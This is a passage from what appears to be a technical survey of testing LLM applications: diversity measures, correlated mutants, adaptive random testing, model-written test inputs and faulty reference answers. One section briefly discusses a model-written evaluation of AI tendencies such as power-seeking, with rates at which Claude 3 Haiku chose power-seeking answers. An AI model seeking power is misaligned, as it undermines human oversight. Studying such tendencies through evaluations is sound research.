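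The score depends on the list of categories. If the tester sorted the same requests by politeness, both sets would score 0. Inputs within a category count as identical, so a thousand restaurant requests with different budgets, ratings and cuisines would also score 0. Entropy is highest when the categories are equally common, which they probably aren't in real requests.

A tester can also measure diversity without a list by using embeddings, the kind of vectors that LLMorph used to compare free-text outputs. The tester averages the distance between the embeddings over all pairs of inputs, which should distinguish the two sets above. But opposites often get similar vectors, a problem Huang and colleagues ran into when checking edits. For example, "rated minimum 4" and "rated maximum 4" may have very similar vectors, although they call for different answers.

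In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested how well each kind of score detects differences in content. They asked crowd workers to write five replies to a prompt, as different as possible, and then to choose one and reword it five times. One prompt asked what the speaker had missed in the first 20 minutes. Replies with varied content included "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?", while the reworded ones included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". A good measure should give the varied set the higher score.

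With the best possible cut-off, the share of distinct word sequences classified 67–77% of the sets correctly, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. The best embedding measure classified 79–90% correctly, and ratings by other people classified 81–95% correctly. Embedding models have improved since 2020, so the gap between them and people may be smaller now.

Tevet and Berant also varied a text generator's temperature. The word-based score followed the temperature more closely than people's ratings did, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the wording. Their models were small and early, but a tester who raises a generator's temperature and sees Self-BLEU fall still shouldn't assume that the new inputs cover new content.

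### Compression distance

A file compressor saves space by storing repeated material only once, so it can also serve as a measure of similarity. Cilibrasi and Vitányi proposed the normalized compression distance (NCD) in *Clustering by compression*:

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}

C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together. If y repeats x, C(xy) is barely more than C(x) and the distance is close to 0. If the texts have nothing in common, C(xy) is about C(x) + C(y) and the distance is close to 1. For example, if x compresses to 50 bytes, y to 60 and the joined text to 70, the distance is (70 − 50)/60, or about 0.33.

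The formula approximates an ideal distance based on the shortest program that could produce each text, which nobody can compute in general. The theory behind the ideal holds only loosely for real compressors. For example, the order of the two texts can change the distance, since C(xy) may differ from C(yx).

NCD needs no language model and works on anything a computer can store, including program code. But it detects shared strings of characters, not meaning, so it would probably give our two sets similar scores. It is also imprecise for very short requests, because the file format's fixed overhead can make up much of the compressed size.

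*Test Set Diameter* (2015) extends the idea from pairs to whole sets of tests for ordinary software. Sets chosen to have a large diameter matched the fault coverage of random sets while being 27–45% smaller. Part of this gain seemed to come from choosing large inputs early, however, and a long input may simply exercise more of a program than a short one.

### Novelty and diversity in InfoSynth

The measures so far describe a set on its own. A tester who generates new inputs from old ones also wants to know how far the new set has moved. Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, define both properties for sets of programming problems. They treat the embeddings of the old problems as a sample from a probability distribution p, and those of the new problems as a sample from a distribution q. For the new set Y and the old set X:

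Diversity(Y) = −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx

Novelty(Y | X) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] dx

Diversity is the continuous counterpart of the entropy over categories, and it is high when the problems are spread out. Novelty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q, the distribution of new problems, from p, the distribution of old ones. It is high when many new problems lie where old ones are rare.

Since p and q are unknown, Garg and colleagues estimate both quantities from distances between neighbours. For each new problem i they measure ν(i), the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the old set, and ρ(i), the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the new set. With n old problems, m new ones and d dimensions, the estimate is

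Novelty ≈ (d/m) Σ log [ν(i)/ρ(i)] + log [n/(m − 1)].

A problem adds to novelty if it is far from its old neighbours and close to its new ones. The diversity estimate rises with the average of log ρ(i).

The scores are useful only for comparing sets. The embeddings have 768 dimensions, too many for a reliable entropy estimate, so Garg and colleagues first project them down to roughly 8–12 dimensions with a method that distorts large distances. Points in a larger set lie closer to their neighbours, which lowers the score, so the compared samples must be the same size. The novelty estimate can be negative, although the true quantity can't. The rankings mostly match intuition. For example, a broad collection of LeetCode problems scored as more diverse than MBPP, a set of simpler and more repetitive problems.

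Garg and colleagues observed that very novel sets tend to be less diverse, because their problems crowd into areas that the old set left empty. Some of this trade-off follows from the definitions. Splitting the logarithm gives

Novelty(Y | X) = −∫ q(x) log p(x) dx − Diversity(Y).

The integral on the right measures how unusual the new problems are relative to the old set. If it stays the same, any gain in diversity comes with an equal loss of novelty. This may explain a discrepancy in the paper. One step of the method generates three candidates and keeps the two least similar to the existing problems. According to the text, this step raises both novelty and diversity, but according to the plot captions, it raises diversity and lowers novelty.

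When Garg and colleagues discarded problems whose generated solutions failed their own tests, then reworded the rest to remove ambiguity, diversity rose but novelty fell. They suggest that the generator has more trouble solving problems unlike those it has seen, so the filter is more likely to remove unusual ones.

### What a thousand mutants are worth

A seed's mutants, meaning its edited versions, lie close to the seed under most of these measures, and they also tend to pass or fail together. If an assistant can't find a trattoria when the request is worded one way, it will probably fail on most other wordings too, so testing a tenth wording adds little information.

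Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one neighbourhood. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the standard correction to Kish, who published it in 1965. If N tests come in equal groups of m, the effective number of independent tests is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. It is unrelated to the ρ(i) in InfoSynth. The denominator is called the design effect.

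For example, if a test set has 100 seeds with 10 mutants each, and ρ is 0.8 for the pass or fail outcomes, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The 1,000 tests are then equivalent to about 122 independent ones, while one test per seed would already be equivalent to 100. If the assistant passes 80% of the tests, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, but treating all 1,000 tests as independent would give 2.5.

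More mutants would barely help, because as m grows, N_eff approaches the number of seeds divided by ρ, which is 125 here. Ten new seeds with one test each would add more information than thousands of rewordings of the old ones. Weaker correlations also matter when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, where the effective number of prompts is about 29% of the actual number.

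The value of 0.8 is an assumption, and published estimates vary. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other harmless edits to eight benchmarks, and split the variance in correctness into a part due to the question and a part due to its wording. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than 25% in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This puts ρ at around 0.5 for the open-weight models and at most about 0.75 for the commercial ones, so the thousand tests would be equivalent to about 180 independent tests for the former and at least about 130 for the latter. *Brittlebench* ran each input once, so the wording part also includes ordinary variation between runs.

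De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, report a much higher figure for 5,180 questions about maintaining industrial equipment, which a program built from 118 rules written by engineers. They give an average correlation within rules of 0.896 and an effective sample of about 130. This looks too pessimistic. Their confidence intervals with the rule as the unit are 3.2 times as wide as those that treat every question as independent. Since the width grows with the square root of the design effect, the design effect should be about 10, which implies roughly 500 effective questions and a correlation near 0.2. (The comparison is rough, because the wider intervals also weight the rules differently. Possibly 0.896 describes the reliability of a rule's average score over some 44 questions, which a correlation of about 0.16 between single questions would produce.)

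The correction still changes the conclusions. For the difference between the two leading models, a test that treated the questions as independent gave p = 0.15, and a test on rules gave p = 0.51.

A team can estimate ρ from its own results if it has enough seeds. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), benchmarks often draw on only 2 to 10 sources, and the usual corrections understate the uncertainty when there are so few.

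### What mutants measure well

Mutants are the right tool for measuring sensitivity to wording because each one is compared with its own seed, so differences in difficulty between seeds cancel out. The correlation that makes the overall pass rate less precise helps here. With ρ = 0.8, comparing each of 100 seeds with one mutant is as precise as comparing two unrelated sets of 500 tests each.

In Romanou and colleagues' results, the worst word-level edit lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. LLM-written paraphrases lowered accuracy much less for most models, including Opus 4.5, which dropped 0.4 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that an LLM may standardise the language as it rewrites, which would make paraphrases easier to answer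 and less diverse. Paraphrases can still expose inconsistency. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), only a minority of models chose the same option for a multiple-choice question and all five of its paraphrases.

### Adaptive random testing

Distance measures can also decide which tests to run. This matters when a team has thousands of logged requests and can afford to check only a few hundred replies. T.Y. Chen, one of the originators of metamorphic testing, proposed adaptive random testing with two colleagues for ordinary programs. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, adapted it to choose from an existing pool of inputs:

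1. Draw a random sample of candidates from the pool.
2. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest test already run.
3. Run the candidate for which this distance is greatest, and remove it from the pool.
4. Repeat until the budget is spent.

If the assistant has already handled "Find me a good trattoria", the method will select a request about a garage over one about a pizzeria, provided the distance measure places the garage request farther away. The method is based on the assumption that failures cluster, so a test near a passing one will probably pass too.

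Yoon and colleagues tested the method on 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with slots for changing text, from two public collections with known answers. The tasks included arithmetic, logic and text classification. GPT-4o-mini answered 26 of the templates, with up to 100 inputs per task, and GPT-4o answered 20, with up to 1,000. They compared three distances: NCD, the cosine distance between counts of two-item sequences (2-grams), and the cosine distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings. They also included test set diameter and a random order. APFD scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when failures appear earlier. A random order scores about 50.

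| Method | Average APFD gain over random order | Significant across the 46 templates? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random testing with NCD | 7.24% | Yes (p = 0.007) |
| Test set diameter | 7.0% | Yes (p = 0.014) |
| Adaptive random testing with 2-grams | Not stated | No |
| Adaptive random testing with embeddings | Not stated | No |

The 7.24% gain is relative and amounts to about 3.6 points of APFD. In the published scores, NCD beat the random order on 29 of the 46 templates, and the median gain was just over one point. A few tasks account for much of the average gain. On a task that asks where a series of movements ends, NCD scored 82.6 and the random order 48.3. On a logic task with three objects, NCD scored 35.6 and the random order 49.9.

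Embeddings did best on some tasks that depend on meaning, such as sorting encyclopedia entries by topic (66.6 against 50.1). They added little on a bracket-balancing task, where NCD scored 71.3, perhaps because strings of brackets have no meaning to embed. Yoon and colleagues suggest using the task to predict which distance will work best, but haven't built a way to do this. A team would therefore have to compare distances on inputs it has already checked.

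Choosing 500 inputs from 1,000 took 67 seconds with NCD, compared with 1,648 seconds with test set diameter. Inputs chosen with NCD also led to outputs with 9.5% more distinct words than randomly chosen inputs did. Longer inputs could explain part of that increase, since the word count included the models' reasoning and wasn't adjusted for length.

### Diverse inputs and diverse failures

In a variant of the method, Yoon and colleagues measured the distance only to tests that had passed, so the search could return to areas where the model had failed. This improved the NCD results on 32 of the 46 templates, though by only 0.96% on average. The extra failures could be near-copies of earlier ones, but Yoon and colleagues consider these useful. For instance, the model twice mistook a company description for a building description because the text mentioned locations. From two such cases, a developer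 can see a pattern to correct in the prompt, whereas a single case might look like an accident.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues that exposing the same problem repeatedly wastes testing effort. It reports preliminary experiments that showed no significant correlation between an input set's diversity and its failure rate, and recommends counting distinct faults instead of measuring the failure rate.

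A test set can have a lot of one kind of diversity and little of the other. Suppose the assistant's code garbles the car's position. Requests for a trattoria, a hotel, a garage and a beach will all fail, so these diverse inputs reveal only one fault. Four similar restaurant requests could instead reveal an ignored rating, an invented venue, a rude reply and an impossible route.

*Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing test inputs by how likely they are to make the model fail, instead of by their diversity. In its experiments on neural networks, diversity measures were especially poor at identifying failing inputs made by small changes, which is how most text mutants are made. But when inputs are ranked by their chance of failing, those at the top can still mostly expose the same fault.

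A tester can measure the diversity of inputs before running the tests, but measuring the diversity of failures requires running them, relying on the oracle and deciding which failures share a cause. That last step is hard for LLM applications because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, a "fault" in a natural-language prompt has no precise definition. Sorokin and colleagues nevertheless make the diversity of failures an explicit goal of their automated search.

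## Asking another language model to write the inputs

A mutant stays close to its seed, so a tester who wants inputs on new topics needs either more seeds or another language model to write the inputs. The tester usually gives this generator a description of the system under test, an instruction and often a few sample inputs. The generator returns candidates, usually in a fixed format that a program can read. The program discards broken or irrelevant candidates, removes duplicates and near-duplicates, and asks for more until the set is large enough.

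The main advantage of model-written inputs is speed. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) says a model can write a set of test questions in minutes, while people need days or months. But people still have to check the questions, and a generator that has social biases or makes up facts can pass these flaws on to the tests.

### Model-written evaluations

The best-known early example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Perez and colleagues published in 2022. One of its datasets has 24,500 multiple-choice questions covering 16 tendencies of AI systems, such as seeking power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions. An early internal version of Claude wrote the rest, one question per call, and crowd workers checked a sample.

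In 2024, participants in a research training programme re-examined this dataset in *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*. If the human-written and model-written questions measured the same thing, a model should answer both similarly. But Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all 16 categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

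The gap shows that the choice of writer can reverse a test's result, but not that the human-written questions were better. An LLM judge scored them 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones, and both groups contained errors such as missing answer choices. With a newer generator, the gap shrank to 2–3 points, but only after the researchers listed topics from the human-written questions in the prompt. They didn't use the list for their final datasets because they didn't want to limit the generator to what people had already thought of.

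In their final pipeline, they ask the generator for 40 questions in one call and tell it not to repeat itself. They also add one of 15 extra instructions at random, such as to use a historical setting or a moral dilemma. A judge model from a different family discards every question that scores below 7. In a further check called limit testing, a model gives each question the best answer it can and the worst answer it can. If it can't produce both, the question is probably confusing, mislabelled or likely to trigger a refusal.

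### PromptPex: tests for each rule in a prompt

The developer of an application usually has a narrower question, which is whether a model follows the instructions in the application's own prompt. Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, derive the tests from those instructions. Their running example is a prompt that gives the model a sentence and one word from it. The model must return only the tag for the word's part of speech, or "Unknown" if none of the listed tags fits. PromptPex works in five steps:

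1. GPT-5 reads the prompt and writes an input specification. In the example, the input is a sentence in natural language and a single word from it.
2. GPT-5 writes output rules, such as "the output contains only the tag". Each rule should be checkable on its own, without the input.
3. GPT-5 inverts each rule. One inverse of the rule above is that the output gives the tag and also its full name.
4. For each rule and each inverse rule, GPT-5 writes test inputs that fit the input specification, along with a reason for each. One inverse rule led to a sentence with the word "Play", which can take several tags and so may tempt a model to return more than one.
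5. The developer runs the tests on one or more models. A judge, o4-mini, reads the prompt and the output and decides whether the output complies.

The first two steps are useful even without the tests. The example prompt is unclear about whether "ice cream" counts as one word, and the extracted specification shows that GPT-5 assumed single words. A developer who disagrees can correct the specification, or the prompt itself, before generating any tests.

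Sharma and colleagues tried PromptPex on 22 publicly available prompts and compared its tests with a baseline that GPT-5 wrote in one step. To make the baseline fairly strong, they asked for valid, diverse and challenging tests, including edge cases, and revised this instruction several times. They ran each test once on each of four models (gpt-oss, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B) and counted the outputs that the judge found non-compliant. PromptPex's tests produced more of these on all four models. The difference was greatest on gpt-oss, the strongest model, where the baseline's tests had difficulty producing failures. Tests written from inverse rules also produced more failures than tests written from the rules themselves, especially on gpt-oss.

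Finding more failures is only better if the failures are real. For a prompt that sorts news articles into categories, PromptPex generated a headline about Google's progress in quantum computing, which fits both technology and business. The prompt doesn't specify how to classify such an article, so if a model returns both categories, the fault is at least partly in the prompt. A developer would want to know this, but it isn't evidence that the model disobeyed the prompt.

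The validity of the tests is also uncertain. Nearly all of them passed a validity check, but the check compares each test with the specification that PromptPex itself extracted. Sharma and colleagues praise PromptPex for using invented words such as "zxylophone" in the tagging example, and fault the baseline for using "12" because it is outside the permitted inputs. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they classify invented words as outside the permitted inputs too.

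They also checked the extracted rules. On average, 89% of a prompt's rules had a basis in the prompt, and the others mostly filled gaps in it. To test whether the rules were complete, they wrote a second prompt from them and compared its failure rates with those of the original. The agreement was 96.8%, but they measured it by cosine similarity, which ignores scale, so a second prompt that failed exactly twice as often everywhere would have scored 100%.

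As an alternative, they turned the extracted specifications into ordinary programs that draw random valid inputs and check the outputs without a judge. This doesn't work for open-ended prompts, such as a request to make a paragraph clearer, and random drawing tends to produce typical inputs instead of borderline ones.

Developers can already use the method outside research. GitHub's *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* (2025) announced a command based on PromptPex, and Microsoft has extended the approach to agents with Agent-Pex. According to Microsoft's documentation, PromptPex can also have a model write the expected outputs. The next section covers how far to trust such answers.

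### Two ways to prompt for restaurant requests

For the in-car assistant, a direct prompt might be "Write 20 varied requests that a driver could make to an assistant that recommends places". The generator would probably return requests for a cheap Italian restaurant nearby, a quiet café, a hotel with parking and a pharmacy open late. These requests are plausible and cover different content, but none is designed to trigger a particular failure in the assistant.

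The rule-based method starts from the assistant's own instructions. Suppose they require a reply of one sentence plus a record with a fixed set of fields, and an empty record if there is no recommendation. The tests might then look like this:

| Output rule | Inverse rule | Request written from the inverse rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reply has exactly one sentence | The reply has several sentences | "Find me an Italian restaurant and tell me how it compares with the others nearby" |
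| The record always gives a price level | The record leaves out the price level | "Take me to the nearest beach" |
| Without a recommendation, the record is empty | The sentence reports no match, but the record contains a venue | "Italian restaurant, rated minimum 5, open at four in the morning" |

Each request tests one instruction, so a failure shows which instruction the assistant broke. However, the method doesn't check whether the assistant respects the driver's minimum rating. PromptPex tells its rule extractor to leave out rules that relate the output to the input, such as "The venue meets the driver's minimum rating." Its judge doesn't receive the request either, so it would accept a restaurant with too low a rating as long as the reply had the right form.

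The tester must also supply the list of venues, because PromptPex doesn't write accompanying data. That list determines whether the third request has a match. PromptPex doesn't handle multi-turn conversations, so it can't test what happens when the driver replies "no, somewhere cheaper".

### The same few kinds of input

A direct prompt can produce a list of 20 requests that looks varied, but repetition becomes a problem when a tester sends the same prompt hundreds of times. *When Fuzzing Meets LLMs* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which discusses testing ordinary software, notes that LLMs tend to give similar answers to the same prompt. It cites an experiment with a protocol for controlling video streams, in which an LLM given only a little information about the protocol wrote test messages that reached 4 of the protocol's 10 states.

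In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for school exercises. Their human-written set had 1,477 mathematics problems from one American curriculum, divided into 20 units. They gave six models the description of each unit and asked for one practice problem at a time. They then removed unclear or unsolvable problems from both sets and compared equal numbers of human-written and model-written problems within each unit.

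All six models were much more repetitive than the human authors on the previous section's measures of word overlap and embeddings. Their Self-BLEU was 73–136% higher and their embedding similarity 41–112% higher. Some of the human authors' variety was only in names and numbers. After Tan and colleagues replaced these with placeholders, the models' Self-BLEU was 25–56% above the human level, according to the published scores.

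They also sorted the problems by what pupils have to do. "Compute" problems, such as solving 3x + 5 = 20, made up about 49% of the human-written set and 81% of the model-written one. Together with "construct" problems, such as drawing a plot, they made up about 96% of the model-written set. Problems that ask pupils to find the mistake in somebody's reasoning made up less than 1%, as did problems that ask them to match an equation to its graph.

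These are exercises rather than test suites, and the human-written set is a carefully edited curriculum rather than a log of what people type. The percentages therefore don't transfer to the in-car assistant, whose real users may also repeat themselves a good deal. But a generator that is repeatedly sent the same description will probably still overproduce the most common kind of input, and new names and numbers will hide this. For the assistant, the result could be hundreds of requests with a cuisine and a rating, and almost none in which the driver changes plans mid-sentence.

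Generated tests may also become easier to check as they become narrower. A program can verify the answer to a "compute" problem, but an explanation of somebody's mistake usually needs a judge. Keeping only easily checked candidates would narrow the set further.

### Where the repetition starts

Developers first train a base model to continue text from a very large collection. They then train it on examples of instructions and answers (instruction tuning), and finally reward it for preferred or correct answers. Researchers have often blamed the later stages for the loss of diversity. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that these stages mostly expose and strengthen preferences that the base model already has.

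They first compared versions of two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, saved after each training stage. Each version answered each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times. After instruction tuning, the answers to most questions already had an average embedding similarity above 0.7, and the later stages raised it only slightly. So the repetition begins before preference training, but this comparison can't show whether instruction tuning caused it.

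Fortier and colleagues tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these showed how to answer a request for a metaphor, but none used the five topics in the test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The tuned model still clearly favoured one metaphor for four of the five topics, and none of these metaphors had appeared in the training examples.

Next, they added one metaphor for each topic to the examples. When that metaphor was already the model's most common choice, its share of the answers rose to 48–92%, depending on the topic. When it was the sixth most common choice, its share was only 1–12%. The model didn't adopt unlikely food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, after one example, and kept comparing time to a river. It learned the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven copies.

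They also tested three base models directly. When asked only to complete a sentence about time, Llama's base model compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When the text before the sentence began like an assistant's reply ("Sure! Happy to help."), 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of OLMo 3's metaphors and 76% of Qwen3's compared time to a thief.

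This is good evidence that instruction tuning isn't needed for repetition, at least for metaphors. It is weaker evidence that the repetition was present before tuning, because the base model's output was varied until the researchers changed the prompt, and an opening in the style of an assistant may lead to a conventional answer. Fortier and colleagues tested only five topics, tuned only one small model and didn't examine the text on which the base models were trained. Still, if they are right, a developer can't expect to remove the repetition by changing only the later stages of training.

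### Remedies

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest remedy for repetition, but it probably does little. A temperature T replaces each word's probability p with p^(1/T), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the most likely word has a probability of 0.87 and thirteen alternatives have 0.01 each. At T = 1.4, which Perez and colleagues used, the most likely word still has a probability of about 0.65. The higher temperature also makes odd words more likely everywhere else, including where they only break the sentence. Fortier and colleagues found similar repetition with looser sampling settings, and the 2024 re-examination of Perez's questions went back to a temperature of 1.

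Rejecting near-duplicates removes copies but doesn't change the kinds of input the generator tends to write. Since fewer than 1% of the model-written mathematics problems required pupils to analyse reasoning, a tester who wanted ten such problems would have to generate more than a thousand on average. The filter also depends on its distance measure, so two "compute" problems with different stories and numbers may both pass.

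Using several generators helps only if their preferences differ. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews evidence that independently trained models often converge on similar answers. Fortier and colleagues found both agreement and disagreement among three models. Two preferred to compare time to a thief and one to a river, so combining them would add some variety, but all three preferred to compare language to a bridge and doubt to a shadow.

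Another option is to ask the generator for variety explicitly. Tan and colleagues tested two prompts that each request 20 problems at once. Verbalized sampling asks the generator to estimate the probability of each response, and negatively correlated sampling asks for responses that represent different teaching values. The table shows how verbalized sampling affected the mathematics problems. Lower scores mean more variety.

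| Source of the problems | Self-BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.394 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2, direct prompt | 0.852 | 0.651 |
| GPT-5.2, verbalized sampling | 0.516 | 0.391 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, direct prompt | 0.803 | 0.536 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, verbalized sampling | 0.462 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct prompt | 0.771 | 0.528 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verbalized sampling | 0.870 | 0.430 |

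For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the two prompts together lowered Self-BLEU by 33.6% and embedding similarity by 28.0%, averaged over the mathematics problems and a second task, commenting on pupils' essays. Tan and colleagues put the remaining gap to human authors at 66.2% and 27.3%, but their published scores for these two models imply only about 30% and 14%. The smaller Llama model reused more of its wording under verbalized sampling than under the direct prompt. Some of the gains may come from writing 20 problems in one call, which keeps the earlier problems in the generator's context.

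Gemini's problems were as varied as the human-written ones when measured by embedding similarity, even with names and numbers masked. But across the models, the share of "compute" problems fell only from 81% to 64%, and problems that require pupils to analyse or connect ideas stayed about as rare. A tester who looked only at the diversity scores could think that the lack of variety had been fixed.

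Tan and colleagues also trained two small models on problems and comments by human authors. This made the models' outputs more varied by both scores, but 96% of the mathematics problems were still "compute" or "construct" problems. One training method, which teaches a model to prefer the human-written version over its own, left only 76% of Llama's problems solvable. For a tester, the added variety would not be worth the unsolvable problems, because each one used as a test input produces a false alarm.

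A more direct method is to list the attributes that should vary and ask for specific values. For the assistant, the tester could ask for a request that names a price limit but no cuisine, from a driver who corrects themselves halfway through. This makes rare kinds of input as easy to get as common ones, provided the tester has thought of them. Jiang and colleagues recommend such prompts, and they tested a related idea on software that connects applications to databases. They gave the LLM rules for how the functions fit together and asked each time for a combination it hadn't yet covered. The resulting call sequences exercised 56% more branches of the code on average than those from plain prompting, and the share of correct sequences nearly doubled. The prompt also contained documentation and example programs, so the rules and requested combinations may explain only part of the improvement.

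Sorokin and colleagues develop the attribute-list approach the most. They use a search to choose which combination of features to try next, and a generator turns each combination into a sentence.

Personas are another attribute the tester can vary, for example by asking for a request as a retired farmer or a courier on a late shift would make it. Roles are among the 15 extra instructions in the 2024 pipeline, but the researchers didn't measure their separate effect. A persona can also replace one kind of repetition with another. According to Dhingra, LLMs default to majority groups without detailed instructions, and often fall back on stereotypes when they write about other groups. A hundred requests from "elderly drivers" might therefore all be polite, confused and about pharmacies.

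Most of these measurements concern the text of the inputs, not their effect on a system. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) is a small exception. It steers a model towards more varied examples of a fixed format, such as email addresses or colour codes, and runs them through two Python libraries that process such data. The more varied inputs raised branch coverage, the share of a program's decision branches that the tests exercise, by 12.89% for one library and 5.14% for the other. However, most of the generated inputs were valid, so they couldn't reach some of the code that handles invalid ones. A pipeline that discards every malformed candidate also fails to test how the application handles the malformed requests that drivers make.

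## Where the expected answers for model-written inputs come from

A mutant often inherits its expected answer from its seed, but a model-written input has no seed, so the tester needs another way to check the output. The generator can supply an answer along with the question, several models can vote on the answer, a judge can grade the output without a reference answer, or a person can check. All four methods make mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends on how good the system under test is.

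### The generator's own answer

The easiest method is to ask a model for the question and the answer together. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models write exam questions this way. The questions came in nine variants and covered computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about what other people believe. Each one included the question text, any answer options, the reference answer, a short explanation and a difficulty level from L1 (simple recall) to L5 (long multi-step reasoning).

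For the English computer-science questions, two more models joined the six, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also answered the questions. It scored 79.0% on its own questions and 88.1% on the other models' questions, even after an automatic filter had removed questions that looked faulty. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 92.7% on its own questions. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so some of the lost marks are ordinary mistakes. Still, whenever a model's answer to its own question is marked wrong, either the reference answer is wrong, the second answer is wrong, or the question has more than one right answer.

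A tester can do a simple check on the reference answers by asking the generator to answer each question again without seeing the reference, then comparing the two answers. This will catch one-off mistakes, but a model that consistently gets a fact wrong will probably repeat the error.

It also doesn't help with requests like the one about the in-laws, where several restaurants would be right but the generator records only one.

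### What a few wrong answers do to the results

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions, each with one right answer, and 5% of its reference answers are wrong. If the system under test answers 95% of the questions correctly, it will miss about 47.5 of the 950 questions with correct reference answers, and the test will rightly count these as failures. It will also correctly answer about 47.5 of the 50 questions with wrong reference answers, and the test will count those as failures too, so about half of the reported failures are false alarms.

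| True accuracy of the system | Real failures on the 950 sound questions | False alarms on the 50 faulty questions | False alarms as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

In general, if w is the share of wrong reference answers and a is the system's true accuracy, the share of false alarms is

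wa / (wa + (1 − w)(1 − a)).

False alarms make up half of the reported failures when the system's accuracy, a, equals the accuracy of the expected answers, 1 − w. As the system improves, real failures disappear but the number of false alarms hardly changes. Bad edits in text mutation have the same effect, for the same reason.

The table leaves out the few faulty questions that the system also gets wrong. Whether they count as failures depends on whether the system's wrong answer matches the generator's. If the two make mistakes independently, leaving these questions out changes the shares by less than two percentage points.

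But the mistakes may not be independent, especially if the generator and the system are built on the same model. Suppose the system is truly right on 900 of the 1,000 questions, and 50 of its 100 mistakes are the same as the generator's 50 mistakes. The test then reports 50 failures, all of them real, and an accuracy of 95%. This looks better than any result in the table, but the test has missed half of the system's mistakes.

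BenchBench offers only indirect evidence of how often this happens. On the English computer-science questions, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on those written by their own family than on the rest, Gemini models scored 1.8 points higher, and Claude models scored 9.1 points lower. Shared mistakes would raise a family's score on its own questions, but so would writing easier questions. Zheng, Luo and colleagues note that a family may also write harder questions than the others, and they treat the gaps as descriptive.

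### Agreement among several models

One remedy is to have several models answer each question separately. The tester can take the majority answer as the reference, or keep only the questions where the models' answers match the generator's.

The benefit of voting depends on the models making different mistakes. If three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, at least two are wrong on only 2.8% of questions. Now suppose half of each model's mistakes come from questions that mislead all three, as when models that apply only the four-year rule all call 1900 a leap year. Then at least two are wrong on about 5.8% of questions, and adding similar models to the vote won't bring the error rate below 5%.

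Panels of judges have the same weakness. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), five judges scored essays on grammar, vocabulary and similar traits. When a judge's score differed from the human label, it was too low in 97–99.5% of cases, depending on the judge. Averaging scores that are all too low doesn't correct them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) makes the same point about short factual answers. Panels can still help when their members differ. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which several small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge.

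People also use agreement between models to choose which answers to review. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), two models compared a system's corrections with the official ones, and people reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed. This saves a good deal of reading, but nobody reviews the cases where both models make the same mistake.

### Hard questions and faulty ones

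Models also disagree about questions that are merely difficult. BenchBench's filter shows how hard it is to separate the two. Ten models answered each question (twelve on the English computer-science set). A separate quality judge then looked at some of the questions, together with the reference answer and a few of the models' answers. It labelled each one clean, badly posed, ambiguous or wrongly answered. Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 survived the filter, or 89%. The survival rate fell steadily with the difficulty that the generator had declared:

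| Declared difficulty | Questions written | Questions kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2,272 | 2,174 | 96% |
| L2 | 4,072 | 3,819 | 94% |
| L3 | 5,350 | 4,784 | 89% |
| L4 | 3,421 | 2,872 | 84% |
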